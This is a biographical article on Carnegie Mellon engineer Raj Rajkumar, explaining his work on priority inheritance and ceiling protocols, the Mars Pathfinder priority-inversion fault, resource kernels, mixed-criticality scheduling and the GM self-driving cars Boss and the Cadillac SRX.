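# Raj Rajkumar: a career from real-time computing to self-driving cars

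## Education and the doctoral work on computer deadlines, 1980s to 1990

Ragunathan (Raj) Rajkumar is a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he holds the George Westinghouse professorship. He became known for theory that lets engineers prove in advance that a computer's programs will meet their deadlines. He later became one of the university's leaders in self-driving cars and founded Ottomatika, whose software drove a car across the United States in 2015.

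Rajkumar studied electronics and communications engineering at the PSG College of Technology in Coimbatore, India, and received his bachelor's degree from the University of Madras in 1984. He then earned a master's degree (1986) and a doctorate (1989) in computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon, according to the university's announcement of his chair (Carnegie Mellon University, 2011). His doctoral adviser was John Lehoczky, who then headed the university's statistics department. The entry *Ragunathan Rajkumar* in Academic Tree, an online genealogy of researchers, lists a second mentor, Lui Sha, a computer scientist who had finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1985.

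The best-known result of those years is *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, in which Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky worked out how programs can share data without making urgent work late. They submitted the paper in December 1987, while Rajkumar was still a student, and it came out in September 1990, when he was already at IBM.

### Tasks, periods and priorities

A real-time system is a computer system whose results must be correct and arrive before a deadline. Flight controls, factory robots and telephone exchanges depend on such systems. Raw speed is a poor measure of their quality. *The Concise Handbook Of Real-Time Systems* (2000), published by TimeSys, a company Rajkumar had founded, contrasts ordinary shared computers, which are designed for a fast average response, with real-time systems, which need a guaranteed worst-case response time.

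Much of the work repeats. One program may read a sensor every 50 milliseconds (ms), and another may update a display every 200 ms. Each repeating activity is a task, the interval between its starts is its period, and a single run of it is a job. In the simplest theory, a job must finish before the same task's next job is due to start, so its deadline is the end of the period. The processor can run only one job at a time, so the operating system gives every task a priority and always runs the ready job with the highest priority. It interrupts ("preempts") a running job as soon as a higher-priority one is ready.

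Priority here means urgency, which is easy to confuse with importance. *What Every Engineer Needs To Know About Rate-Monotonic Scheduling* (Zalewski, 1995) gives an example with three jobs. The most important one needs 6 units of time and has a deadline at 10. The other two need 2 units each, with deadlines at 5 and 4. If the most important job goes first, it finishes at 6 and both of the others are late. If it goes last, the jobs finish at 2, 4 and 10, all on time.

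The usual rule for repeating tasks is rate-monotonic scheduling, which gives tasks with shorter periods higher fixed priorities. Liu and Layland described it in 1973 in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*. They also showed that n independent tasks will all meet their deadlines if their combined share of the processor is no more than n(2^(1/n) − 1), where each task's share is its execution time C divided by its period T. That limit is 100 percent for one task, about 83 percent for two and 78 percent for three, and it falls toward 69 percent as the number of tasks grows.

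A processor can't always be filled to 100 percent without tasks missing their deadlines. TimeSys' handbook illustrates this with two tasks that only just meet theirs. The first needs 41 ms every 100 ms, the second needs 59 ms every 141 ms, and both start at time zero. The first runs until 41 ms and the second until 100 ms, when the first is due again and occupies the processor until 141 ms. If the second task needed slightly more time, it would have to wait until 141 ms to finish and would miss its deadline, although the two tasks use only about 83 percent of the processor. Such cases are rare, and tasks whose periods divide evenly into one another can use the whole processor.

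### Priority inversion

Liu and Layland's limit applies to independent tasks, but tasks in real software share data. If one task reads a record while another is halfway through changing it, the first task gets garbled data. Programmers prevent this with a lock (the 1990 paper uses a kind called a binary semaphore). A task takes the lock before using the shared data and releases it afterwards, and any other task that needs the lock must wait. The code between taking and releasing the lock is called a critical section.

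So an urgent task sometimes waits for a less urgent one. That is priority inversion, and a little of it is the unavoidable price of keeping data consistent. The trouble comes from a third task. Take three:

- The high-priority task needs 10 ms every 50 ms.
- The medium-priority task needs 45 ms every 100 ms and uses no lock.
- The low-priority task needs 20 ms every 200 ms, and for 5 of those it holds a lock that the high task also uses.

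Suppose the low task has just taken the lock when the other two become ready at time zero. The high task starts, needs the lock at once and has to wait. The low task needs only 5 ms more to finish its critical section, but the medium task outranks it, so the medium task takes the processor and keeps it until 45 ms. The low task then finishes its critical section at 50 ms, and the high task runs from 50 to 60 ms, missing its 50 ms deadline. The medium task has delayed the most urgent task in the system without ever using the lock, and each further medium task would add its own running time to the delay. Because such tasks also recur, the wait has no fixed limit, and engineers call this unbounded priority inversion.

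Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky credited the first discussion of this problem to Butler Lampson and David Redell, who had met it in the programming language Mesa and whose paper on it dates from 1979. Lampson and Redell proposed that a process should run shared code at the priority of the most urgent process that ever enters that code. Another solution is to forbid all preemption during critical sections. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky accepted this only for very short sections, because a long one would delay urgent tasks that never touch the shared data.

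### The basic inheritance protocol and its faults

Priority inheritance raises a task's priority only when a more urgent task is waiting for a lock it holds. The task then runs at the priority of the most urgent task waiting, and returns to its previous priority when it leaves the critical section. Inheritance also passes along a chain, so if a low-priority task blocks a medium-priority task that is blocking a high-priority one, the low-priority task inherits the high priority.

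In the example, the low task inherits the high priority at time zero, so the medium task can no longer interrupt it. The low task releases the lock at 5 ms, and the high task finishes at 15 ms, 35 ms before its deadline. The medium task runs from 15 to 50 ms, pauses for the high task's next job, and finishes at 70 ms, well before its 100 ms deadline. However, it waits 5 ms for a lock it never uses. The authors called this push-through blocking and considered it necessary, because otherwise the medium task could delay the high one again.

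Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky proved a limit on this delay, which was arguably more valuable than the rule itself. Under basic inheritance, each less urgent task can delay a given job for at most one critical section, and each lock can delay it at most once. With three less urgent tasks and four locks, the job waits for at most three critical sections. An engineer can calculate this limit before the program runs.

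The authors describe two remaining faults, one of which is deadlock. A less urgent task takes lock B and is about to take lock A when a more urgent task preempts it, takes A and then requests B. Each task now holds the lock the other needs, so neither can continue. Lending priority does not resolve this. Programmers can prevent it by always taking locks in one agreed order, but the protocol itself does not enforce that order.

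The other fault is chained blocking. A low-priority task takes lock A, then a medium-priority task preempts it and takes lock B. If a high-priority task then arrives needing A and then B, it has to wait for the other two tasks to finish their critical sections, one after the other. More locks and tasks make the chain longer, so although the wait has a limit, that limit may be too large to be useful.

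The published rule also contains a mistake about when a task gives back a borrowed priority. It says that a task leaving a critical section returns to the priority it had on entering. Suppose a low-priority task holds lock A and enters a second critical section under lock B, and an urgent task then begins waiting for A. When the first task releases B, it returns to its low priority even though it still holds A and the urgent task is still waiting. A medium-priority task can then run first, as before. A simple fix is to recompute the task's priority after each release, based on the tasks still waiting.

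### The priority ceiling protocol

The second protocol in the paper prevents both deadlock and chained blocking. Unlike the first, it requires the designer to know in advance which tasks use which locks, because each lock gets a priority ceiling equal to the priority of the most urgent task that may use it. A task may enter a critical section only if its priority is higher than the ceilings of all locks that other tasks hold. Otherwise it waits, even if the lock it needs is free, and the task blocking it inherits its priority.

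The ceiling rule prevents the earlier deadlock. The less urgent task holds B when the more urgent task arrives and requests A, which is free. The more urgent task also uses B, so B's ceiling equals that task's priority. The system refuses the request because the task's priority is not higher than the ceiling. The less urgent task then inherits the more urgent task's priority, takes A, finishes with both locks and releases them. The more urgent task can then take both.

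In the chained case, the low-priority task holds A and the medium-priority task requests B. Because the high-priority task also uses A, the ceiling of A equals the high-priority task's priority, so the medium-priority task has to wait before it can lock anything. When the high-priority task arrives, it has to wait for only one critical section.

Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky proved that, in general, no job waits for more than one critical section of less urgent tasks. Suppose two less urgent tasks could both delay job J. Both must already be inside critical sections when J arrives. The second got in only because its priority was above the ceilings of all the locks the first held. But the first can delay J only if one of those ceilings is at least as high as J's priority. The second task would then have to outrank J, which contradicts the assumption that it is less urgent. Deadlock is impossible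 for a similar reason. A task that enters a critical section while others hold locks has a priority above the ceilings of all those locks, which means it will never need any of them.

The result applies only to a single processor and to jobs that do not pause themselves, for instance to wait for a disk. A job that pauses itself n times may have to wait for n + 1 critical sections. The protocol also refuses some locks that could be granted without harm. The authors sketched two refinements that refuse fewer locks, but acknowledged that the first does not change the worst case.

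Practitioners have mostly used simpler schemes. *Priorities and Mutual Exclusion*, a set of university lecture notes, describes the full ceiling protocol as more complex to implement than its rivals and adds that Linux does not support it. TimeSys' handbook lists a shortcut in which a task runs its whole critical section at the ceiling priority. Blocking is still limited to one critical section, provided that the task does not pause inside its own. Lampson and Redell had proposed almost the same scheme for Mesa.

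### The deadline test

Once the wait has a known maximum, it can go into Liu and Layland's test. Number the tasks from the shortest period to the longest and write Bi for the longest time that task i may have to wait for a less urgent one. Under the ceiling protocol, task i meets its deadlines if

C1/T1 + C2/T2 + ... + Ci/Ti + Bi/Ti ≤ i(2^(1/i) − 1)

The C/T terms cover the task's own work and every interruption by more urgent tasks. The last term counts the wait as extra work for task i. Each task needs a separate check. For the three tasks above, B is 5 ms for the high task and, because of push-through blocking, also 5 ms for the medium one. It is zero for the low task because no task has lower priority.

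| Task | Left side | Limit | Meets its deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10/50 + 5/50 = 0.30 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Medium | 10/50 + 45/100 + 5/100 = 0.70 | 0.828 | Yes |
| Low | 10/50 + 45/100 + 20/200 = 0.75 | 0.780 | Yes |

With only one lock, basic inheritance gives the same figures. Without inheritance, the high task in the example above waits 50 ms, its line becomes 10/50 + 50/50 = 1.20, and the test fails.

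Tasks that fail the test may still meet their deadlines, because the limit is deliberately cautious. Lehoczky, Sha and Ye Ding had published an exact test for independent tasks in 1989, and Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky added the waiting term to that test too. They applied it to three tasks that together use about 95 percent of the processor, far over the simple limit, and showed that all three still finish on time, though in the worst case the second finishes exactly at its deadline. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky later received the Simon Ramo Medal of the engineers' institute IEEE (2016) for the wider body of theory that includes these tests. Rajkumar also wrote a book on the locking problem, *Synchronization in real-time systems* (1991).

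### Mars Pathfinder

The paper is famous outside the field because of NASA's Mars Pathfinder, which landed on July 4, 1997. Some days later, after the spacecraft had begun gathering weather data, its computer started to reset itself. Two accounts of the cause circulated that December. Jones (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, reported on a conference talk by David Wilner, chief technical officer of Wind River Systems, which made the spacecraft's operating system, VxWorks. Eight days later Glenn Reeves, who had led the flight software team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), sent out a correction. Reeves had briefed Wilner himself, without his notes, and admitted that he "sure did get it wrong", so his written account is the better source.

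Pathfinder's computer exchanged data with its instruments over a shared connection eight times a second. One task, bc_sched, set up each exchange. Another, bc_dist, distributed the data that came back and had to finish before bc_sched next ran. The weather-instrument task, ASI/MET, had a much lower priority. It took a lock inside a standard VxWorks message-passing service, and several medium-priority tasks preempted it before it could release the lock. Then bc_dist needed the same lock to deliver new weather data, and had to wait while the medium-priority tasks kept running. When bc_sched next ran, bc_dist had not finished, so bc_sched reported an error and the computer reset. Data already collected survived, but the rest of that day's program had to wait until the next day.

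JPL's engineers found the fault on the ground by repeatedly running the same activities in the laboratory, with a tool that recorded what the operating system was doing. Reeves wrote in *Priority Inversion*, a 1999 article, that they took under 18 hours to reproduce and diagnose the failure. VxWorks already offered priority inheritance as an option for its locks, but Wind River had left it off in this service for speed. The team changed the setting that controlled how the service created its locks.

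This was less simple than it sounds, because the setting applied to every lock of that kind, not only the one that caused the fault. Wind River studied the side effects and expected little loss of performance, JPL tested the change extensively, and the team then sent the spacecraft a software patch. Jones reported instead that engineers had typed the fix into a debugging tool that happened to still be on board. Reeves also acknowledged that the fault had appeared before landing, but nobody could reproduce it then. He wrote that the team had "just missed" this lock, though others in the flight software had inheritance switched on.

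The spacecraft therefore needed the basic inheritance protocol. The ceiling protocol, the more original half of the paper, played no part. Wilner had nonetheless told his audience that the heroes included some people from Carnegie Mellon, whose names he could not recall, who had first identified the problem and proposed the solution. Sha, Lehoczky and Rajkumar were in the room, and the audience cheered them. A few weeks later Fred Schneider (1998), a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out on the RISKS forum, a mailing list on computer failures, that Lampson and Redell had been first to both identify the problem and propose the solution. He added that they had given no quantitative analysis of their scheme, which Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky supplied. Schmitt (2021) still repeated the mistaken credit in *Three Papers With Illinois CS Ties Recognized by IEEE TCRTS*, which reported the paper's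 2020 Test-of-Time Award.

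## IBM, the return to Carnegie Mellon and operating systems with guarantees, 1989 to 2010

After his doctorate, Rajkumar joined IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, as a research staff member; *Priority Inheritance Protocols* lists this address for him. He then returned to Carnegie Mellon, first to its Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center where Lui Sha had worked, and later to the Computer Science Department. His papers give only rough dates for the later moves. From March 1996 to March 1999 he led a contract in the Computer Science Department for DARPA, the US military's research agency. By April 2008 he was in Electrical and Computer Engineering, according to *Distributed Resource Kernels* (Lakshmanan and Rajkumar, 2008).

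The record of the IBM years is thin, but Rajkumar's main subject was still locks, now on computers with several processors. He had begun this work as a student with *Real-time synchronization protocols for multiprocessors* (1988), written with Sha and Lehoczky. The proofs for a single processor do not hold for several. An urgent task on one processor may need a lock held by a task on another. The holder can inherit the urgent task's priority and still be interrupted by a more urgent task on its own processor. On a single processor this would not matter, because the more urgent task would have delayed both anyway, but with two, the first processor may sit idle.

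Rajkumar and his colleagues extended the priority ceiling protocol in two ways. In the version for processors with shared memory, a task holding a lock that other processors need runs at a higher priority than all ordinary work until it releases the lock. In the other version, one processor runs all the critical sections for a given lock on behalf of the rest. This version needs no shared memory, so it also suits networked computers. Besides his 1991 book on locking, Rajkumar has co-edited another book, according to InformIT's publisher biography, *Raj Rajkumar*.

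### Reserving part of a computer

A proof that programs will meet their deadlines assumes that each one stays within its stated execution time. If a high-priority program runs longer, perhaps because a fault has put it into an endless loop, it keeps lower-priority programs off the processor and the proof no longer applies. Conventional real-time operating systems of the 1990s did not prevent this, so Rajkumar's group designed the resource kernel, an operating-system core that guarantees each program a reserved share of processor time and other resources.

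*End-to-End Reservation Services in Real-Time Mach* (Rajkumar, Juwa and colleagues, 2001) collected the group's papers on the idea. Before the resource kernel, Clifford Mercer and others had built processor reservations into Real-Time Mach, a Carnegie Mellon operating system. Microsoft's experimental Rialto system had similar goals. The resource kernel added control over deadlines, protection against priority inversion, and reservations for resources other than the processor.

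A program requests C units of processor time in every period T, to be received within a deadline D, which may be shorter than the period. It also specifies when the reservation should start and how long it should last. The kernel then calculates whether it can meet this request and every earlier one in the worst case, when all the programs become ready at once. Programs with shorter deadlines have higher priority. In the table below, programs P, Q and R come from one of the group's experiments, and S is a hypothetical program added later.

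| Program | C | T | D | Latest finish | Kernel's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 ms | 20 ms | 10 ms | 5 ms | Admit |
| Q | 10 ms | 40 ms | 30 ms | 15 ms | Admit |
| R | 10 ms | 60 ms | 45 ms | 30 ms | Admit |
| S | 20 ms | 80 ms | 50 ms | 80 ms | Refuse |

R finishes at 30 ms because it needs 10 ms and must wait for one run of Q and two of P. S would receive only 10 of its 20 ms by its deadline, so the kernel rejects it and the other three programs keep their guarantees. The kernel would admit S if its deadline were 80 ms, although the four programs would then use about 92 percent of the processor. The group used an exact test because Liu and Layland's simple limit for four tasks is 76 percent. On a 120 MHz Pentium, the test took 25 microseconds with one reservation and 195 with twenty, and the kernel runs it only when a program requests a new or larger share.

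The kernel also measures what each program uses, because admission alone would not stop a faulty program from overrunning its reservation. Once P has used its 5 ms, its reservation is empty until the next 20 ms period begins, and the type of reservation determines whether P can keep running until then. With a hard reservation, P stops. With a firm one, it may continue only if the processor would otherwise be idle. With a soft one, it competes for leftover time with programs that have no reservation.

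Rajkumar and his colleagues tested this with three programs in endless loops, one for each type, while many other looping programs competed for the processor. They set the hard reservation at 10 percent of the processor, then raised it to 15 percent and later cut it to 5. The program received exactly those shares. The program with the firm reservation also kept to its share, and the one with the soft reservation always got at least its reserved share. With reservations, P, Q and R all finished well before their deadlines. Without reservations, their finishing times varied widely and they often missed their deadlines.

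Programs with reservations still share locks, so the kernel applies priority inheritance. It also adds up how long each program waits for less urgent ones and sends a warning if the total exceeds what the program can tolerate.

Disk access was harder to guarantee because the disk's head has to move between blocks of data and the kernel can't interrupt a read that has already started. In one test, a program had to read 48 kilobytes every 250 ms, finishing within 162 ms each time, while seven other programs used the same disk. With a reservation, it missed 2 of 400 deadlines, partly because the file was scattered across the disk, which the admission test had not accounted for. Under the traditional method, which serves requests in the order the moving head reaches them, the program completed only 248 of its 400 reads. The guarantee reduced the disk's total throughput by 3 to 30 percent, depending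 on where the files were. The group could have eliminated the remaining misses by assuming the longest possible head movement every time, but then the kernel could have guaranteed very little.

The group next adapted the design for ordinary operating systems. *Resource-Centric Real-Time Kernel and Middleware Services* (Rajkumar, 2002) described versions for Linux, called Linux/RK, and for Windows NT. On Windows the group ran a real-time version of the Java programming language. Its audio software performed much better than the ordinary Java equivalent, although tests also showed that Windows NT itself lacked firm timing guarantees. The group also added nested reservations, which let an application or a group of users hold a share and divide it among its own programs. Lakshmanan and Rajkumar later extended the resource kernel to programs that run across several computers and must meet a joint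 deadline.

Someone still has to know C, which changes from one machine to another. The kernel can help by running a program under a hard reservation and adding up the time it uses, but a later run may take longer.

### Q-RAM

A reservation guarantees the share a program requests but doesn't determine how large that share should be. Video, for example, is acceptable under many conditions at 12 frames a second but looks better at 30. In 1997, Rajkumar, Chen Lee, John Lehoczky and Daniel Siewiorek published the quality of service (QoS)-based Resource Allocation Model, or Q-RAM, which treats the choice as an optimization problem.

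Each program i receives a share xi of the resource. Its utility function Ui gives the value of its output at that share, the weight wi gives its importance, and mi is the smallest share with which it works acceptably. Q-RAM chooses the shares to

maximize w1U1(x1) + w2U2(x2) + ... + wnUn(xn)

subject to x1 + x2 + ... + xn ≤ the total available, and xi ≥ mi for every program.

Extra resources usually bring diminishing gains. On an internet call, cutting the delay from 200 to 50 ms helps much more than cutting it from 50 to 12.5 ms. If the utility functions are smooth and all have this shape, in the best division every program that gets more than its minimum would get the same weighted gain from a little more processor time. If one would gain more than another, moving a little time to it from the other would raise the total. The algorithm therefore gives every program its minimum, then gives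 more time to the program with the largest weighted gain. When that gain has fallen to the level of the next program's, it gives more time to both, and so on until no time is left.

Some improvements come in steps, such as turning encryption on. For these cases the group offered a greedy method, which repeatedly makes whichever purchase brings the most value per unit of resource, and showed that it can go wrong. Suppose two programs compete for half of a processor:

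- Program A gains 1 point of value for each 10 percent of the processor, but at 40 percent its value jumps to 10.
- Program B gains 3 points for each 10 percent, up to a maximum of 6 points at 20 percent.

The greedy method starts with B, gives it 20 percent and leaves 30 percent for A, and the total is 9 points. Giving A 40 percent and B 10 percent would total 13 points.

In the 1997 paper, Rajkumar and his colleagues solved the problem only for a single resource, although their model allows several. They also left open which program to drop when the minimums don't all fit. The utility functions are arguably the weakest part. Engineers can often measure how well a control system performs, but Rajkumar and his colleagues acknowledged that the value of better sound or pictures may be subjective.

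### Tasks of mixed criticality

To save money, manufacturers put more and more functions on one processor, so a car's anti-lock brakes might share a processor with its DVD player. De Niz, Lakshmanan and Rajkumar (2009) used this example in *On the Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Task Sets*. A task's criticality is its importance, or how much harm its failure would do. Steve Vestal of Honeywell had published the first deadline analysis for mixed-criticality systems in 2007.

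Rate-monotonic scheduling gives higher priority to tasks that repeat more often, regardless of how critical they are. *Exact Analysis of ZSRM Mixed-Criticality Scheduling of Sporadic Tasks*, a later paper that Rajkumar co-wrote with Andersson, de Niz and colleagues, gives a small example of the danger. A minor task needs 2 units of time every 4. A vital task repeats every 10 units and must finish within 8. It normally needs 2.5 units, but in an overload it needs 5. The minor task has the higher priority and uses 4 of the first 8 units. That leaves 4 for the vital task, so in an overload it misses its deadline.

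The obvious remedies also fail. A hard reservation of 2.5 units would stop the vital task in the middle of an overload, perhaps to let the minor task run. De Niz and his colleagues made this objection to strict isolation in general, and it applies to the resource kernel's own hard reservations. A reservation of 5 units would not pass the admission test. Giving the vital task the higher priority would make the minor task finish its first job at 4.5 and miss its deadline at 4, even without an overload.

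The paper's alternative, zero-slack rate-monotonic scheduling, keeps the usual priorities for as long as it safely can. Before the system runs, engineers calculate the latest time at which stopping all less critical work would still let each task finish an overload. For the vital task, that time is 5. It has run from 2 to 4 by then, and in an overload it would need 3 more units, exactly the time left before its deadline. If the vital task has not finished at 5, the scheduler suspends the minor one.

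In a normal run, the vital task finishes at 5.5. The minor task then resumes and finishes at 6.5, before its second deadline at 8. In an overload, the vital task runs until 8 and just meets its deadline, while the minor task misses its own. The minor task is guaranteed to meet its deadlines only if the vital task stays within its normal time.

A flaw in the original scheduler let a suspended job resume once one critical task had finished and then delay another. A later version abandons the less critical job if the task that displaced it has overrun its normal time. Andersson and colleagues supplied exact tests for both versions. They reported that the scheduler had run in Linux and in VxWorks, the operating system Pathfinder used, and that a modified version had protected a drone's flight controls from overloads in its vision software. They called the scheduler, their own work, one of the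 most practical ideas in the field. In later simulations by other researchers, two rival methods were more likely to handle a randomly chosen set of tasks, although a small fraction of the sets worked only with zero-slack scheduling.

Self-driving cars still face the same underlying problems. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists deadlines, mixed criticality and shared resources among the things a car's software has to manage. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Lui Sha, 2026) applies the term priority inversion to machine vision, where a neural network that spends equal effort on every part of an image may be late to process the part that matters for safety. This is good evidence that the concept has lasted, but not that today's cars use resource kernels, Q-RAM or zero-slack scheduling.

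### TimeSys and cyber-physical systems

Rajkumar also took real-time computing into business. Carnegie Mellon University describes him as the primary founder of TimeSys, a Pittsburgh company that specialized in embedded Linux, which runs on computers built into other products. TimeSys was in business by 2000, while his university group was still working on Linux/RK.

The research described so far mostly takes periods and deadlines as given. In a car or an aircraft, they depend on how fast the machine moves and how quickly it must react. Engineers therefore began to study computers together with the machinery they sense and control, as cyber-physical systems. In an announcement of an honor, the university, Rajkumar's employer, credits him with an "instrumental" part in helping to launch the National Science Foundation's research initiative on such systems, but gives no details of what he did.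 The initiative has applications from health care and farming to aerospace. In 2010 he started the field's main conference, the International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems (ICCPS), sponsored by the professional societies ACM and IEEE. It takes place each year during Cyber-Physical Systems Week, alongside meetings on real-time computing and sensor networks.

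## The turn to self-driving cars and the sale of Ottomatika, 2000 to 2015

Rajkumar's work on cars grew out of a partnership with General Motors (GM). In *HAV Systems and Robotics Engineering*, Rajkumar (2017) told Pennsylvania lawmakers that Carnegie Mellon had worked with GM's research division for 17 years on making vehicles smarter, which puts the start at about 2000. For more than ten of those years, they had also worked on automating them.

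A self-driving car is also a real-time system. Its software must sense the car's surroundings, plan a path, and control the steering, brakes and throttle, repeating each step many times a second. At 70 miles per hour, a plan that arrives a tenth of a second late starts about 3 meters behind the car. More computers would help, but they take up space and need power and cooling, so in practice many programs share a few processors. This raises the scheduling problems Rajkumar studied in his doctoral work.

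### The Urban Challenge

Carnegie Mellon and GM had their first big success with a self-driving car in the Urban Challenge, a race that DARPA held on November 3, 2007. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA had already held two desert races, on courses with no moving obstacles, to speed up the research. In 2004 the best vehicle, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, covered 7.4 of the 142 miles. A year later five vehicles finished, with Stanford's a few minutes ahead of two from Carnegie Mellon.

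The Urban Challenge added traffic. *Urban Challenge* (2006), from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes the task as a 60-mile course through a mock city, which vehicles had to finish in under six hours with no human control. They had to obey California's traffic laws, merge, park and take their turn at intersections. Of the 89 teams that registered, 11 reached the final, held on a former air base in Victorville, California. DARPA put about 50 human-driven cars on the roads there, but there were no pedestrians or traffic lights.

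Six vehicles finished, three of them without human help. Boss, a modified Chevrolet Tahoe built by Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Racing team with GM and other companies, won the $2 million prize. It took 4 hours and 10 minutes, about 19 minutes less than Stanford's car, and averaged 14 mph. The course was about 53 miles long, although Rajkumar and the university have both since given the distance as 60. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *First-Place Finish* that many of the robots had made good decisions, so speed decided the result.

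### How Boss drove

Boss had 17 sensors, mostly radars and lidars, which measure distance with laser light. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, describe 60 programs running on ten processors and divided into four groups:

- Perception combined the sensor data into a model of the road, the fixed obstacles and the other vehicles, including where each vehicle would be over the next few seconds.
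- Mission planning found the fastest route to the next checkpoint.
- Behavioral software applied the traffic rules and decided when to change lanes or enter an intersection.
- Motion planning worked out the exact path.

On an ordinary road, the motion planner picked several points a fixed distance ahead, some in the middle of the lane and some to either side. It calculated a gentle and a sharp path to each point, using a model of how quickly the Tahoe could turn, brake and accelerate. It then scored the paths on smoothness, distance from obstacles and distance from the middle of the lane, and the car followed the best one.

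To follow another car, Boss used a simple rule that Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2007), in *Tartan Racing*, set out before the race:

commanded speed = speed of the car ahead + K × (actual gap − desired gap)

The desired gap was one car length for every 10 mph, with a fixed minimum, and K set how strongly Boss reacted to a difference between the actual and desired gaps. If both cars are doing 20 mph and a car length is 5 meters, the desired gap is 10 meters. If the actual gap is 16 meters and K is 0.5 mph per meter, the commanded speed is 23 mph, and it falls back to 20 as the gap closes. The rule works only if the gap measurement is fresh.

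At a four-way stop, the software marked an area extending three meters back from each stop line and recorded when a car's front bumper entered it. The first car to arrive went first. If no car moved for 10 seconds, Boss went ahead at no more than 5 mph.

The team also assumed that its own software would fail. When Boss found no safe path down a lane, it tried to reach a point 20 meters ahead, then points farther on, up to about 40 meters. If that failed, it backed up 10 meters to look at the obstacle from a different position and tried again. After further failures, it made a U-turn if there was an oncoming lane to turn into. Boss needed this recovery system 17 times in the final. The first attempt worked in 14 of those cases, usually without an onlooker being able to tell. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues considered the system a key element of the win (*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*,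 2008).

One of the other three cases came from a programming error. A car waiting ahead of Boss at a stop line drove off, but the planner did not update that car's position and kept treating the way as blocked. Boss eventually turned around and drove an extra 2.7 kilometers.

During qualifying, Boss stirred up a cloud of dust, its software classified the dust as an obstacle, and the car was stuck for about a minute. Proofs that software meets its deadlines do not catch such mistakes, because the software can produce a wrong answer on time. Urmson and his colleagues knew of no formal method that could prove a whole self-driving car correct, so they relied on more than 3,000 kilometers of automated driving and a playbook of over 250 traffic situations. They acknowledged that such tests would probably not be enough for a car on the market, since it is too easy to build a system that passes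 the tests and fails elsewhere. Boss also did not show that the software could run on limited hardware, because its ten processors had power to spare and the team did not have to put much effort into making the programs efficient.

### Rajkumar's part in the team

Tartan Racing had 45 members. William "Red" Whittaker, a robotics professor, led the team, and Chris Urmson led the development of Boss as director of technology. Bryan Salesky was in charge of the software, Dave Ferguson of planning, John Dolan of behaviors and Paul Rybski of perception.

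Rajkumar's role is less clear. He was an author of the team's 2007 technical paper and of its main account of the race in 2008. *Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Racing Team* (Doyle, 2007), a tribute by the local congressman, lists him among about 50 people. None of these three sources gives his role. According to Wikipedia's biography of Rajkumar, he led the systems engineering group and sat on a three-member executive committee that oversaw the team. This claim is unverified but plausible, because Doyle wrote that the university's joint laboratory with GM brought system engineering skills to the team, and Rajkumar headed a GM laboratory there by 2011.

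### The Cadillac SRX

After the race, GM and Carnegie Mellon University set up a joint laboratory for autonomous driving in 2008, with Rajkumar as co-director. In January 2011 the university announced that he had received the George Westinghouse Professorship in Electrical Engineering for leading its automotive research. GM and the university renewed their five-year agreement in December 2013.

The laboratory's next car was a 2011 Cadillac SRX. GM had asked for a vehicle that looked normal, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Beyond "Boss"* (2013), whereas Boss had carried bulky sensors on the outside. *Towards a Viable Autonomous Driving Research Platform* (Wei, Snider and colleagues, 2013) describes the car. Its authors included Rajkumar, Dolan and GM's Bakhtiar Litkouhi.

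The team built six lidars, six radars, a video camera and a thermal camera into the car's body. Radar measures speed and works well in bad weather but reveals little about an object's shape. Lidar shows shape but is more expensive and less reliable in bad weather. Cameras are cheap and can read signs and traffic lights, but they make more recognition errors. At least one type of sensor covered every obstacle within 200 meters, and at least two types covered everything within 60 meters.

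The car used satellite signals, wheel speeds and motion sensors to find its position to within 1.5 centimeters in good conditions. When the satellite signal dropped out, the error could approach a meter within a few minutes. The map might also be wrong by several meters. The software therefore compared lane markings and the shape of the road with the map, which kept the car in the middle of its lane.

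Much of the software came from Boss, including its division into perception, mission planning, behavior and motion planning. Each part of the system ran at its own rate. The distances in the last column are calculated from a speed of 70 mph, which the car could reach while driving itself.

| Part of the system | Runs per second | Time between runs | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, brake and throttle control | 100 | 10 ms | 0.3 m |
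| Lidars | 50 | 20 ms | 0.6 m |
| Video camera | 30 | 33 ms | 1.0 m |
| Five of the radars | 20 | 50 ms | 1.6 m |
| Long-range radar | 12.5 | 80 ms | 2.5 m |
| Motion planner | 10 | 100 ms | 3.1 m |

Each plan covered the next 5 to 10 seconds, and the controller corrected the car's course about ten times before the next plan arrived.

All this ran on four small computers in the spare-tire compartment, cooled by the car's air conditioning, with a fifth for the touch screen. The four had identical hardware, which made the programs' timing easier to predict and allowed a failed computer's programs to move to another. Some programs could have a backup copy already running (a hot standby), while others could have one started after the failure (a cold standby). The system could also drop some functions to keep the rest running. Two separate networks kept the computers connected if one switch failed,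 and backup batteries could run the steering and brakes for more than 10 minutes while the car looked for a safe place to stop.

Wei and colleagues wanted the car to cope with any single failure because an ordinary owner would not be a trained engineer ready to take over. The prototype SRX could not yet do this. Its red emergency button returned the car to manual control, which is safe only with a driver at the wheel. A separate remote stop, for when nobody was in the car, applied both the brakes and the parking brake. The team had tested the car for over a year on a closed field and public roads, but still planned to test several fault-handling modes and measure the car's driving statistically.

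The paper also argued that Google's self-driving car was much less likely to reach the market because it depended on one expensive roof-mounted lidar and a detailed map made in advance. That was a poor forecast, since Google's project became Waymo, which went on to run driverless taxis with lidar and detailed maps.

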